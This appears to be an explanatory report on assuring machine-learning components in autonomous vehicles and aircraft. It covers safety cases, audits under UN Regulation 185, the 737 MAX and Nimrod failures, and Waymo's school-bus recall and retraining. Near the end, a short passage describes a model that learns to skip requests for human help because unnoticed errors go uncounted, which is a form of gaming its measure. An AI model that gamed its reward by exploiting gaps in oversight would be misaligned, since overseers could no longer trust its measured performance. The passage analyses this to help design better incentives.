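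Claim 2 looks strongest, because 30,000 encounters without a miss support a limit of 1 in 10,000 with 95 per cent confidence. The developer found those encounters by using a larger neural network to search thousands of hours of video and mark every pedestrian. If the larger network overlooked a pedestrian, that encounter was left out of the test, and a miss by the detector would not have been counted. Claim 2 therefore assumes that the larger network found every pedestrian, and nobody has tested that assumption.

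If the larger network overlooks 1 pedestrian in 1,000, the recordings contain about 30 people it did not mark. The two networks learned from similar pictures, so the detector might miss half of them too. Its true miss rate would then be about 1 in 2,000, five times the claimed limit, even if the test found no misses.

To check the assumption, people could watch a random sample of the video without seeing the labels. If they find 3,000 pedestrians and the larger network marked them all, it probably overlooks no more than 1 in 1,000. After adding the detector's own limit of 1 in 10,000, the developer could claim only a combined limit of about 1 in 900. Supporting a limit near 1 in 10,000 would take far more checking by hand, or a search with a sensor that does not depend on the camera image, such as a laser scanner.

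### UL 4600 and AMLAS

The American standards organisation UL published UL 4600, a safety-case standard for autonomous vehicles and similar products, in 2020. Koopman, the critic of Waymo's remote assistance, led the drafting. The standard lists topics that the developer's safety case has to address, along with mistakes that are easy to make, but it sets no pass mark and prescribes no particular test. The developer can leave out some topics if it explains why they don't apply. An independent assessor then checks the case. The assessor may work for the developer if given enough independence.

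Such lists are good at exposing a forgotten hazard, such as a pedestrian in a wheelchair, but less good at exposing weak reasoning about a hazard the developer did consider. The developer also has to justify how much risk is acceptable, so two companies could both conform to UL 4600 with different accident rates.

UL 4600 covers the whole vehicle. AMLAS, a method that Richard Hawkins and colleagues at York published in 2021, covers one ML component that developers train on labelled examples before it goes into service. AMLAS stands for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. It has six stages, and each produces part of the argument as well as the evidence for it:

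1. Define the component's role and the safety requirements it inherits from the system.
2. Turn these into requirements for the model, such as a maximum miss rate at 30 metres.
3. Justify the data.
4. Justify the choice of model and how the developer trained it.
5. Verify the model on data that the training team did not use.
6. Show that it still meets its requirements in the finished system.

Much of this overlaps with EASA's learning assurance, but AMLAS supplies ready-made argument patterns, so a developer has to say why each record supports a claim. At the third stage, the developer has to address whether the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. A proper answer on accuracy would explain how the developer knows that the labels include every pedestrian. A developer could still fill in the pattern by writing "we used a state-of-the-art labelling network", without showing that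 no pedestrians were missed.

### Measurements that can show a claim is false

Even a sound safety case can become wrong after approval, because streets and people's behaviour change. UL 4600 therefore calls for safety performance indicators (SPIs). An SPI is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim in the safety case. When the measurement crosses the threshold, the developer has to treat the claim as false until it has investigated, whereas a change in an average detection score creates no such obligation.

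For claim 2, suppose the robotaxis also carry laser scanners, and staff review each case in which the scanner found a person and the camera network did not. If the fleet has 20,000 encounters a month, a camera network at the claimed limit would miss two people a month on average. It would miss seven or more by chance in fewer than one month in 200, so seven is a reasonable threshold.

If the miss rate quadrupled, the count would cross this threshold within two months about 90 per cent of the time. If the rate only doubled, it would take nine months on average. A lower threshold would shorten these times but cause more false alarms.

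A safety performance indicator (SPI) can also test an assumption before anybody gets hurt. For example, a developer can use data from its fleet to count how often pedestrians step out from behind parked vans. If they do so more often than the developer assumed in its simulations, the calculated crash rate is wrong even if every car has stopped in time.

The company usually chooses its own indicators and thresholds, so an auditor should ask where each threshold came from. If the threshold is 50 misses a month, the detector could miss twenty times as often as claimed and usually still not trigger an investigation.

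In a proposal for the guidance on Regulation 185, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, UN experts also distinguish SPIs, which monitor the automated driving system, from key performance indicators (KPIs), which show whether the company's safety management system works. The average time to investigate a reported near miss would be a KPI.

### What auditors examine under Regulation 185

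An auditor can examine the company's safety management system (SMS), the safety case, or the vehicle itself, but a good result for one does not guarantee a good result for the others. A well-run company can build a poor detector, and a car can drive well for months even though its maker has no reliable way of learning about faults.

| | What Regulation 185 requires | What an auditor can check | What a good result leaves open |
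|---|---|---|---|
| SMS | Processes for managing safety from development until after sale, subject to audit | Procedures, staff interviews, records of how the company handled past hazards | Whether this car is safe |
| Safety case | Claims, arguments and evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk | Whether the evidence supports each claim and covers the ODD | Whether the evidence is accurate |
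| Vehicle | Safe driving, fallback and handover, among other functions | Behaviour in simulation, on a track and on the road | How often rare failures occur |

According to Sidley's account, the draft global regulation requires the safety management system (SMS) to cover periodic independent audits, both internal and external. The duties also apply to suppliers, software developers and service providers, according to Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*. This matters when a carmaker buys its pedestrian detector, because the supplier may be the only company that knows how the data was labelled.

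Under Regulation 185, the type-approval authority reviews the safety case. Countries that adopt GTR 26 may use a designated assessor instead, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Regulators also audit the manufacturer's analysis of which situations the car could meet. According to Sidley, they also judge whether the simulations and other test environments are suitable, and may demand demonstrations, audits or more tests. An assessor would have to ask for the original video and the labelling method, as well as the test report, to find the flaw in claim 2.

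Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes some of the criteria for this review. The manufacturer must give the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage", and the assessor considers the combined results from simulation, track and road. A manufacturer therefore cannot rely on high mileage without showing which conditions it covered. Foretellix, which sells software that measures coverage, goes further and concludes that miles driven do not count as evidence. The passages it quotes don't support that, since road testing is one of the three sources.

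The older UN regulations on cybersecurity (155) and software updates (156) also require an authority to certify a company's management system. The certificate lasts at most three years, after which the authority must reassess the system. Regulation 185 will probably work similarly once it is in force.

Under the older rules, one authority can certify a company's management system while another approves its vehicle. Germany reported a case in which this split made assessment and enforcement difficult, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to amend UN R155 and UN R156* (2026). An authority that finds a fault in the vehicle may be unable to withdraw the management system's certificate. The proposal was for one authority to handle both certification and approval, and the UN working party adopted amendments on these arrangements in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *GTR26 and UN R185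 Guidance and Interpretation Document* (2026).

When countries recognise each other's approvals, the competence of the authority granting the approval is especially important. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, Switzerland asked about the clause on what authorities must be able to do, and the United Kingdom replied that it applies only to those granting approvals. A country that accepts a foreign approval therefore needs no experts of its own, and may be unable to tell whether the foreign authority's review was sound.

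GlobalAutoRegs reports that in May 2026 the drafting group put the safety-case requirements on its list of items to amend or improve. A new series of workshops on applying the rules began in October, with Canada, France and Japan as co-chairs. Associations representing technical inspection companies and carmakers share the secretariat. They know the practical problems best, but carmakers are the inspectors' clients, so the governments will have to watch for interpretations that suit both industries.

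The United States does not require an audit of this kind. NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (January 2025) proposed a voluntary scheme for evaluating and overseeing automated vehicles. Until such a scheme exists, a company that wants an outside assessment has to arrange one itself.

### The audits that Waymo commissioned

Waymo announced in November 2025 that the German testing company TÜV SÜD had audited two of its programmes over several months (Waymo, 2025). Waymo said it was the first driverless company to complete both kinds of audit. TÜV SÜD had earlier reviewed Waymo's programme for working with police and other emergency services.

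| | Safety-case programme | Remote assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | How Waymo creates claims, finds evidence and manages the process | Training and day-to-day practice |
| Method | Review of policy documents, interviews with staff | Review of the programme, site visit of several days |
| Standard | A best practice from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group, and ISO 15026-2 | An AVSC best practice on remote assistance |
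| Result announced | Waymo follows all the AVSC guidance and satisfies the ISO standard | Waymo's policies and practices follow the best practice |
| Shortcomings announced | None | None |

Waymo did not say in the announcement who paid for the audit, though the company that commissions an audit normally pays for it. Payment does not make the result wrong, and TÜV SÜD has a reputation to protect. But outsiders have only Waymo's summary, so they can't tell whether the auditors found nothing to criticise or Waymo first fixed what they criticised.

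ISO 15026-2 specifies what an assurance case must contain and how its parts fit together, but a safety case can meet that standard and still contain a false claim. TÜV SÜD examined how Waymo manages its safety cases, and the announcement includes no verdict on whether the cars are safe. The crash comparisons are much better evidence on that question.

The remote-assistance audit has the same limit. Two months after the announcement, a Waymo agent wrongly told a car in Austin that a school bus had no active signals. An audit should therefore measure how often agents answer wrongly, for example by testing them on recorded scenes whose correct answers are known. One mistake does not show that TÜV SÜD was careless, because properly trained staff can still answer wrongly.

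The industry also helps write the standards. Waymo (2024) quoted its head of safety best practices as saying that the company had "spent years informing industry best practices". Companies with experience of driverless cars ought to contribute to standards, but they are unlikely to write one that they would fail.

### How delegated checking failed on the 737 MAX

The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX is the best-documented recent case of an authority relying too heavily on a company to check itself, though it involved no machine learning. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, a faulty sensor reading made a function called MCAS push the nose down repeatedly.

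Boeing classed an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as a major failure because it assumed that pilots would recognise and counter it within about four seconds. This classification allowed MCAS to rely on one sensor at a time. If Boeing had classed the failure as catastrophic, the FAA's rule against single failures would have prohibited the design.

The assumption about pilots was never properly tested. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing had simulated the nose-down movement without the other alarms that a faulty sensor sets off. The US House transportation committee said in its final report (2020) that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. Boeing did not report this to the FAA.

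US law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's employees to check designs on its behalf. About 1,500 people at Boeing had this role, and an FAA office with fewer than 50 staff oversaw them. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate. The employees doing these checks also depended on Boeing for their careers. In a 2016 company survey cited by the House committee, 39 per cent of respondents reported perceiving possible undue pressure.

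Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now review and validate the assumptions about human behaviour behind a critical design feature before it delegates the related findings. It must also approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and companies face penalties for interfering with those employees' work. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details about systems that can move the controls without a pilot's command. The Act also required the FAA to make large manufacturers adopt a safety management system, and the FAA did so in 2024.

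The FAA still delegates certification work to manufacturers because it could not hire enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, and because a manufacturer's engineers usually know the design best. This is even more likely to be true of a neural network, whose developers may be the only people with the data and equipment to test it thoroughly. But an expert panel set up under the Act reported in 2024 that Boeing's reorganised system still made retaliation possible, for instance through decisions about pay.

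The rule about human assumptions applies directly to ML components. For example, a runway detector belongs to a lower hazard class if the pilots would notice a misplaced bounding box. Its auditors should ask for an experiment in which pilots saw wrong boxes among hundreds of correct ones, with the other alarms and distractions of a real approach.

### Whether safety cases encourage wishful thinking

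The best-known criticism of safety cases arose from an aircraft accident. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished a safety case for the Nimrod less than two years earlier, but it did not deal with this danger properly.

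*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of an official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the work as paperwork to confirm this. When BAE Systems presented the work as complete, it had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and 30 per cent unclassified.

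In 2011 Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued that people asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will stop when they have enough. She would rather have engineers try to show that it is unsafe. In Claim 2, for example, a developer pleased with 30,000 encounters and no misses has little reason to ask how the encounters were found, whereas one miss would have led someone to look at the video.

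One safeguard is to appoint a reviewer whose job is to find flaws in the safety case. Independence alone is not enough. The Ministry of Defence's independent adviser on the Nimrod aircraft, QinetiQ, supported the safety case without having read BAE's reports. A reviewer also needs access to the raw evidence, enough time to study it, and more to gain from finding a flaw than from agreeing.

Another reply is to make the authors state their doubts. For every important claim, they write down what could make it false, what they did to check, and what doubt remains. "The labelling network may have overlooked people" would then appear beside claim 2, and an auditor could ask what the developer had done about it. Haddon-Cave favoured something similar. He wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and rename them "risk cases". But authors tend to list the doubts they can answer, and they cannot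 list doubts that have not occurred to them.

A regulator that can run its own tests is not limited to the problems that the developer thought to include in the safety case. NHTSA covered the camera in Tesla's cars and found that the Autopilot recall had not changed when the warnings began. A review of Tesla's paperwork would probably not have revealed this. But a regulator can run only a small number of tests, and 30 staged encounters without a miss would show only that a detector misses no more than about 1 pedestrian in 10.

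A miss would be far more informative. If the detector missed only 1 pedestrian in 10,000, the chance of any miss in 30 encounters would be 0.3 per cent. The developer could object that the regulator had chosen the hardest conditions, such as dark clothing at dusk, and that the claimed miss rate was an average over the whole ODD. To prevent this, the regulator can require a separate limit on the miss rate for each difficult condition before testing begins.

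## Correcting a deployed model: from a reported failure to an approved update

If a crash report or a regulator's test shows that a network misses pedestrians at dusk, the developer usually collects more examples, retrains the network and sends the new version to every vehicle, because there is no faulty line of code to correct. The new version is a different component from the one examined before release, and aviation, road and rail law differ on who has to examine it.

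### What may change without a new approval

EASA's proposed specifications exclude models that keep learning in operation, but a controlled offline update is still possible. Engineers collect data from service, retrain a copy of the model on the ground, verify it, freeze it, and release it as a numbered version.

In European aviation, the new version is a change to an approved design. EASA must approve a major change, while a company with the right design approval may approve a minor one itself. A change is minor only if it has no appreciable effect on reliability or other characteristics that bear on airworthiness. A developer can easily show this for a corrected spelling on a display, but showing it for a retrained network is much harder, so a new version of a runway detector would probably count as major. In rail, the proposer similarly starts by deciding whether the change is significant.

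For road vehicles, UN Regulation No. 156 requires the manufacturer to assess, before each software update, whether it affects an approved system. If it does, the manufacturer must contact the approval authority, which may extend the existing approval or require a new one. The manufacturer must also record the purpose of the update, the systems it affects and the evidence that it works. If installation fails, the vehicle must return to the previous version or to a safe state. The initial assessment is the weak point, because a manufacturer that wrongly decides an update doesn't affect an approved system can release it without the authority's review. The authority may find out only when it next audits the company's update process.

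In the United States, a company can change its driving software without NHTSA's approval. If it decides the old software had a safety defect, it must file a recall, even when the remedy is a download that takes a few minutes. The filing can come months after the repair. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), filed in May 2025, concerned software that predated a November 2024 release.

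After a recall, the manufacturer must send NHTSA eight quarterly reports and then three annual ones, as the agency reminded Waymo in *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). The reports track how many vehicles have received the remedy. Like the figure for Tesla's Autopilot recall, this number doesn't measure whether the remedy worked. It can start at 100 per cent for a robotaxi company that owns its whole fleet, since the company may have updated every car before it files.

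### Why retraining can break behaviour that worked

A network uses the same weights in many situations, so a change that corrects one mistake can cause another. For example, a toy detector scores each object on how person-shaped it is and how dark it is. It multiplies the first score by 0.8 and the second by 0.1, adds the results, and reports a pedestrian if the total is at least 0.50. After it misses someone in dark clothes, the developer retrains it on similar pictures, and the weight for darkness rises to 0.4.

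| Object | Shape | Darkness | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in dark clothes | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.48, missed | 0.72, found |
| Shadow on the road | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.25, ignored | 0.52, reported as a pedestrian |

The car now brakes for shadows. A weight of 0.2 would have been enough to detect the pedestrian, and the shadow would have scored only 0.34. But training usually keeps raising the score of a labelled pedestrian after it has passed the limit, and the new pictures contained no shadows to counteract this. Developers reduce the problem by mixing the new examples with the old training data, but they cannot rule it out because nobody knows which situations depend on which weights.

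Developers use regression testing, which means running the old and new versions on the same recorded cases and examining every case where the result changed. An overall score can hide these changes. Suppose the old version missed 100 of 100,000 recorded pedestrians and the new one misses 60. The retraining may have corrected 40 misses and caused none, or corrected 90 and caused 50. If those 50 are all people in wheelchairs, the new version may be unacceptable even though it misses fewer people overall. A developer can guard against this by setting a separate limit for each group and condition before the test, and by keeping every past failure as a permanent test case.

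The library contains only situations already recorded, and a developer who keeps adjusting the model until it passes will gradually fit it to those situations. The library may also have too few recordings of a small group, such as people in wheelchairs, to show that new misses are rare.

Testing the network alone can also miss faults in how other software handles its new outputs, since that software may depend on some feature of the old ones. To find such faults, the developer has to replay the recordings through the whole driving system.

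### Waymo and stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has its stop arm out. Waymo's software contained features that keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), these features caused no trouble until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend. After that, the software sometimes judged that a Waymo car waiting for a school bus was in the way, and the car drove on.

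Waymo does not say in the report whether the new prediction method was a trained network. Either way, the fault was a regression, because after one part of the system changed, an older part that relied on it began to cause dangerous behaviour.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo has installed the August release on much of the fleet |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus and then passes it; Waymo later identifies this as the first known case |
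| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation after a media report of an incident in Atlanta |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to release a fix outside its normal schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the fix in stages |
| 20 November | The Austin school district counts 19 violations and demands a pause |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A car passes a bus in Austin after a remote agent's wrong answer |
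| 23 January | The NTSB opens its own investigation |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens a recall query into whether the fix was adequate |

The August release may not explain every incident. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, a period that began before the release.

Austin's school district had good evidence because its buses carry cameras that film passing cars. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter to Waymo, describes a car that drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Five of the 19 violations came after 5 November, when Waymo assured the district that software updates were in place. The district concluded that the updates were not working. But Waymo did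 not finish updating its cars until 17 November, so its assurance was premature, and some of the five violations may have involved cars still running the old software.

The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Four days later, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had done so or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused to stop, saying it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

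In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test with two of its cars. Two or three more violations followed, according to a district official in School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. The remote agent's mistake came in January, and the NTSB lists another incident two days later, involving a bus on a special-needs route. Between August and early March the district issued 25 tickets (The Texas Tribune, 2026).

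Those counts suggest that the fix helped. The district reported 1.5 violations a week up to 20 November. If its counts of violations and tickets are comparable, it recorded about six more over the next 12 or so school weeks, or one every two weeks. A drop that large would be unlikely by chance. But the cars were still breaking the law regularly after a recall that Waymo had described as fully carried out.

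NHTSA's recall query covers 2,895 vehicles. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the agency says that most of the incidents it identified happened after the fix, while Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. Neither statement shows how well the fix worked. To use invented numbers, if cars passed 20 buses in the two months before the fix and 30 in the ten months after it, 60 per cent of the incidents would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate fell from 10 to 3. Waymo's statement covers a period that includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. It also counts only citations, and the first known case, in September 2025, did not lead to one.

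Knowing how often Waymo's cars met stopped school buses would settle much of this. In December 2025, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo for that number for each car. But the agency's summary of the new query marks even the total number of incidents as confidential, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post based on the filing. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate the number of incidents per encounter before or after the fix.

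Waymo cites its overall record in its defence. It told The Independent that its cars have one-twelfth as many crashes with injured pedestrians as human benchmarks would predict, and no car has struck a child in the school bus incidents. Human drivers also pass stopped buses, and Waymo's Safety Board considered how often they do so before deciding on the recall. The comparison with human drivers helps in judging whether the fleet is safe overall, but it is a poor reason to tolerate a known fault that every car shares. An assistant chief of the school district's police told The Texas Tribune that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas the Waymo cars kept getting them.

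### Which part of the loop failed

Detection worked fairly well. Waymo's own monitoring recorded the September case, and its engineers noticed the rising rate and found the cause in October.

Testing before the August release did not catch the fault. Waymo said in January that its cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week, so it should have had plenty of recordings to test with. Waymo links 12 citations over seven weeks to the fault. If its cars had 2,000 encounters a week in the autumn, that is about one citation per 1,200 encounters. Replaying 3,000 recorded encounters with the new software would then have had a 92 per cent chance of reproducing the fault at least once, if the replay was accurate. The chance would have been higher still because some violations led to no citation.

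Waymo also left out the interim restriction. It knew the cause by the end of October but kept driving during school-run hours while it prepared and installed the fix. Its most serious failure was not confirming that the fix worked. In its recall report, Waymo gives the date by which every car had the new software, but no measurement of how the cars behaved with it. The fix addressed one cause, and the January incident with the remote agent had another. A company that counts violations per encounter after a repair, rather than installations, will notice the second cause.

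Waymo acted faster in April 2026, when an unoccupied car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove into it. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company used weather controls and map changes the same day to keep its cars off fast roads that might flood. This narrowed the operational design domain (ODD) without retraining. Waymo filed the recall on 6 May, while still developing the final remedy.

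An operating restriction protects people only while it is in force. In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they might enter closed construction zones on freeways, and it restricted freeway driving in the meantime. It resumed freeway service in the summer. In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after three of them had entered closed construction zones in Burlingame on separate occasions (Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*). Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide and filed another recall on 19 November, again without a finished remedy (The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). Here too, the company seems to have treated a repair as successful before it had enough evidence.

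### A complete audited loop

The sequence in the following table combines the rules and proposals already described: the European and American reporting duties, the update records under Regulation 156, EASA's learning assurance, the performance indicators in UL 4600, and NHTSA's questions to Waymo. No authority requires the whole sequence. All the deadlines except the legal ones for reports are suggestions.

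| Step | Owner | Record | Deadline | Auditor's question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Fleet monitoring team | Events and exposure, by software version | Weekly count | How many events did outsiders find first? |
| Preserve data | Vehicle operator | Original sensor data, outputs, model version, exchanges with remote staff | 24 hours | Can someone else replay the event? |
| Triage | Safety engineer outside the development team | Severity, decision and reasons | One working day | Which events did the engineer dismiss, and why? |
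| Restrict the ODD | Head of operations | Excluded places, times and conditions | Same day if someone could be hurt | Did any car break the restriction? |
| Report | Manufacturer or operator | Report with the recording attached | Legal deadline | Does the report match the recording? |
| Find the cause | Development team | Reproduced failure and tested explanation | First findings in 30 days | Does the explanation cover every event? |
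| Retrain | Development team | Added data, labels and training settings | None; the restriction stays until the repair is ready | Who checked the new labels? |
| Re-verify | Separate test team | Old and new results for each condition | Before anyone approves the update | What got worse? |
| Approve | Authority, or the company's safety board where the law requires no approval | Decision and the evidence behind it | Before release | Could the approver have refused? |
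| Release in stages | Head of operations | Version on each vehicle, rule for stopping | Stage lengths fixed in advance | Did the rule ever stop a release? |
| Confirm | Monitoring team, with an outside auditor | Events and exposure since release | Date calculated from the exposure needed | What evidence closed the case? |

The restriction comes before the search for a cause because a company can often tell where a fault occurs long before it knows why. Retraining has no deadline because a fixed date would pressure the developer to release an unfinished repair, and the restriction already gives the company a reason to hurry by costing it money every day.

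NHTSA's December 2025 request is a good model for an auditor because it covers records from nearly every step. For each incident, Waymo had to state the exact software version, when the car requested remote assistance, and whether Waymo took the car off the road afterwards. It also had to supply video from at least 30 seconds before a possible violation to 30 seconds after it, the path the software had planned, and the movements it had predicted for other road users. The August release had changed the prediction method, so the predicted movements could directly reveal the cause. The agency also requested every relevant design change since March 2020 and any planned for the next 120 days.

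Its weakness is that it came after the incidents. A company that kept these records from the start could answer within days, and an auditor could check them before anything went wrong.

### The loop with numbers

Suppose a robotaxi company runs 500 cars that each drive 100 miles a day. In its safety case, the company claims that there will be at most two events per million miles in which the camera network misses a pedestrian whom the laser scanner finds. One month the fleet drives 1.5 million miles and records 8 such events, when the company expected at most 3. These numbers are invented.

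If events occur independently at the claimed rate, the chance of 8 or more is

P(X ≥ 8) = 1 − (e⁻³ × 3⁰/0! + e⁻³ × 3¹/1! + … + e⁻³ × 3⁷/7!) ≈ 0.012

or about 1.2 per cent. That justifies an investigation but does not prove a fault, since a company that watches many indicators will sometimes get such a result by luck.

The engineer doing the triage watches the eight recordings. Six took place at dusk, when the fleet drives a tenth of its miles. If the time of day made no difference, six or more of the eight would fall at dusk in about one of every 43,000 months like this one. An engineer who searches for enough patterns will eventually find one by chance, but this one is unlikely enough to justify acting on it. The company stops driving at dusk the same day, which reduces its mileage by a tenth.

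The developers find that the training data contained few pictures of people beside parked vans in low light. They add more, retrain the network and compare it with the old version in every condition. After approval, the company releases the new version in stages and lets only the updated cars drive at dusk.

| Stage | Cars with the new version | Days | Miles on the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
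| 1 | 25 | 10 | 25,000 |
| 2 | 250 | 14 | 350,000 |
| 3 | 500 | 22.5 | 1,125,000 |
| Total | | 46.5 | 1,500,000 |

The first stage can detect only a large increase in the event rate. The company would expect 0.13 events in 25,000 miles at the rate that prompted the investigation, 5.3 per million miles, so seeing none would be almost no evidence that retraining had lowered the rate. If retraining had instead raised it to 100 per million, the company would have a 92 per cent chance of seeing at least one event, with only 25 cars exposed.

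Under the zero-failure rule, supporting the original claim with 95 per cent confidence requires 1.5 million miles without an event, which takes nearly seven weeks. A single event would raise the requirement to about 2.4 million miles.

The test is hard to pass. A repair that only just brings the rate back to 2 per million has a 5 per cent chance of achieving 1.5 million clean miles, and one that brings it down to 0.2 per million has a 74 per cent chance. After about 560,000 clean miles, the company could make the weaker claim that the new version's rate is below 5.3 per million, provided it treats the old rate as exact. It should say which claim it is making, because "the update worked" could mean either.

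The miles also have to include the conditions in which the fault occurred. If the company kept its cars off the road at dusk, 1.5 million miles without the fault would be no evidence about how they drive at dusk. For the school bus fault, the test should count encounters with stopped buses instead of miles. A summer without the fault would be almost no evidence, because few school buses run then.

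Waiting for events on the road to confirm the repair is acceptable here because another sensor catches each miss. If the company could learn of a miss only from an injury, it would have to confirm the repair with recordings, track tests and supervised driving before letting the updated cars drive unsupervised at dusk.

### When human feedback becomes training data

People who report failures and answer the software's prompts also produce data that developers can use for retraining, though some of it is misleading.

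Failures are reported more often where someone is looking for them. Suppose cars illegally pass 20 school buses in each of two districts. One district has cameras on its buses and reports 19 of the violations, while the other relies on its bus drivers and reports 2. A developer who retrains on these reports will learn mostly about the first district's buses and streets, and may conclude that the second has few violations. To correct for this, the developer can have people review a random sample of school bus encounters from every district, whether or not anyone reported a violation.

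Labels are inconsistent when people interpret the same question differently. In the January incident, the car's software prompted the remote agent to say whether there was a school bus "with active signals". An agent might reasonably answer no if the stop arm has only just begun to move, but passing a bus at that moment is among the behaviours NHTSA is investigating. If a developer used such answers as labels, the network would be trained on contradictory labels for nearly identical pictures. Written rules for borderline cases help, and so does having two people label each picture. If each person gets 5 per cent of labels wrong, independently of the other, they disagree on 9.5 per cent of the pictures, which a third person can settle, and make the same mistake on only 0.25 per cent.

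Real mistakes are less independent than that, because the software requests help mainly when a scene is hard to interpret. The developer should therefore correct old labels when better evidence arrives, such as video from the bus. Otherwise, an agent's wrong answer could enter the training data as correct, and retraining would reinforce the error it was meant to remove.

The choice of measure can cause harm even when every label is right. Suppose developers train a model to decide when to ask a remote agent for help, with a penalty of 1 for each request and 50 for each error that someone notices. If a request always prevents the error, asking is the cheaper choice when

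chance of an error × share of errors that someone notices × 50 > 1

If people notice every error, the model learns to request help whenever the chance of a mistake is above 2 per cent. If they notice only one error in ten, the threshold rises to 20 per cent, so the car will continue without help even when it has a 19 per cent chance of being wrong. The model's score improves because it requests help less often and most of the extra errors go unnoticed, so they aren't counted.

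A manager whose bonus depends on a falling number of reported events gains as much from discouraging staff from reporting as from preventing failures. A company can weaken this incentive by having an independent team search randomly chosen recordings for events, and by judging managers on the share of those events that their staff had already reported.
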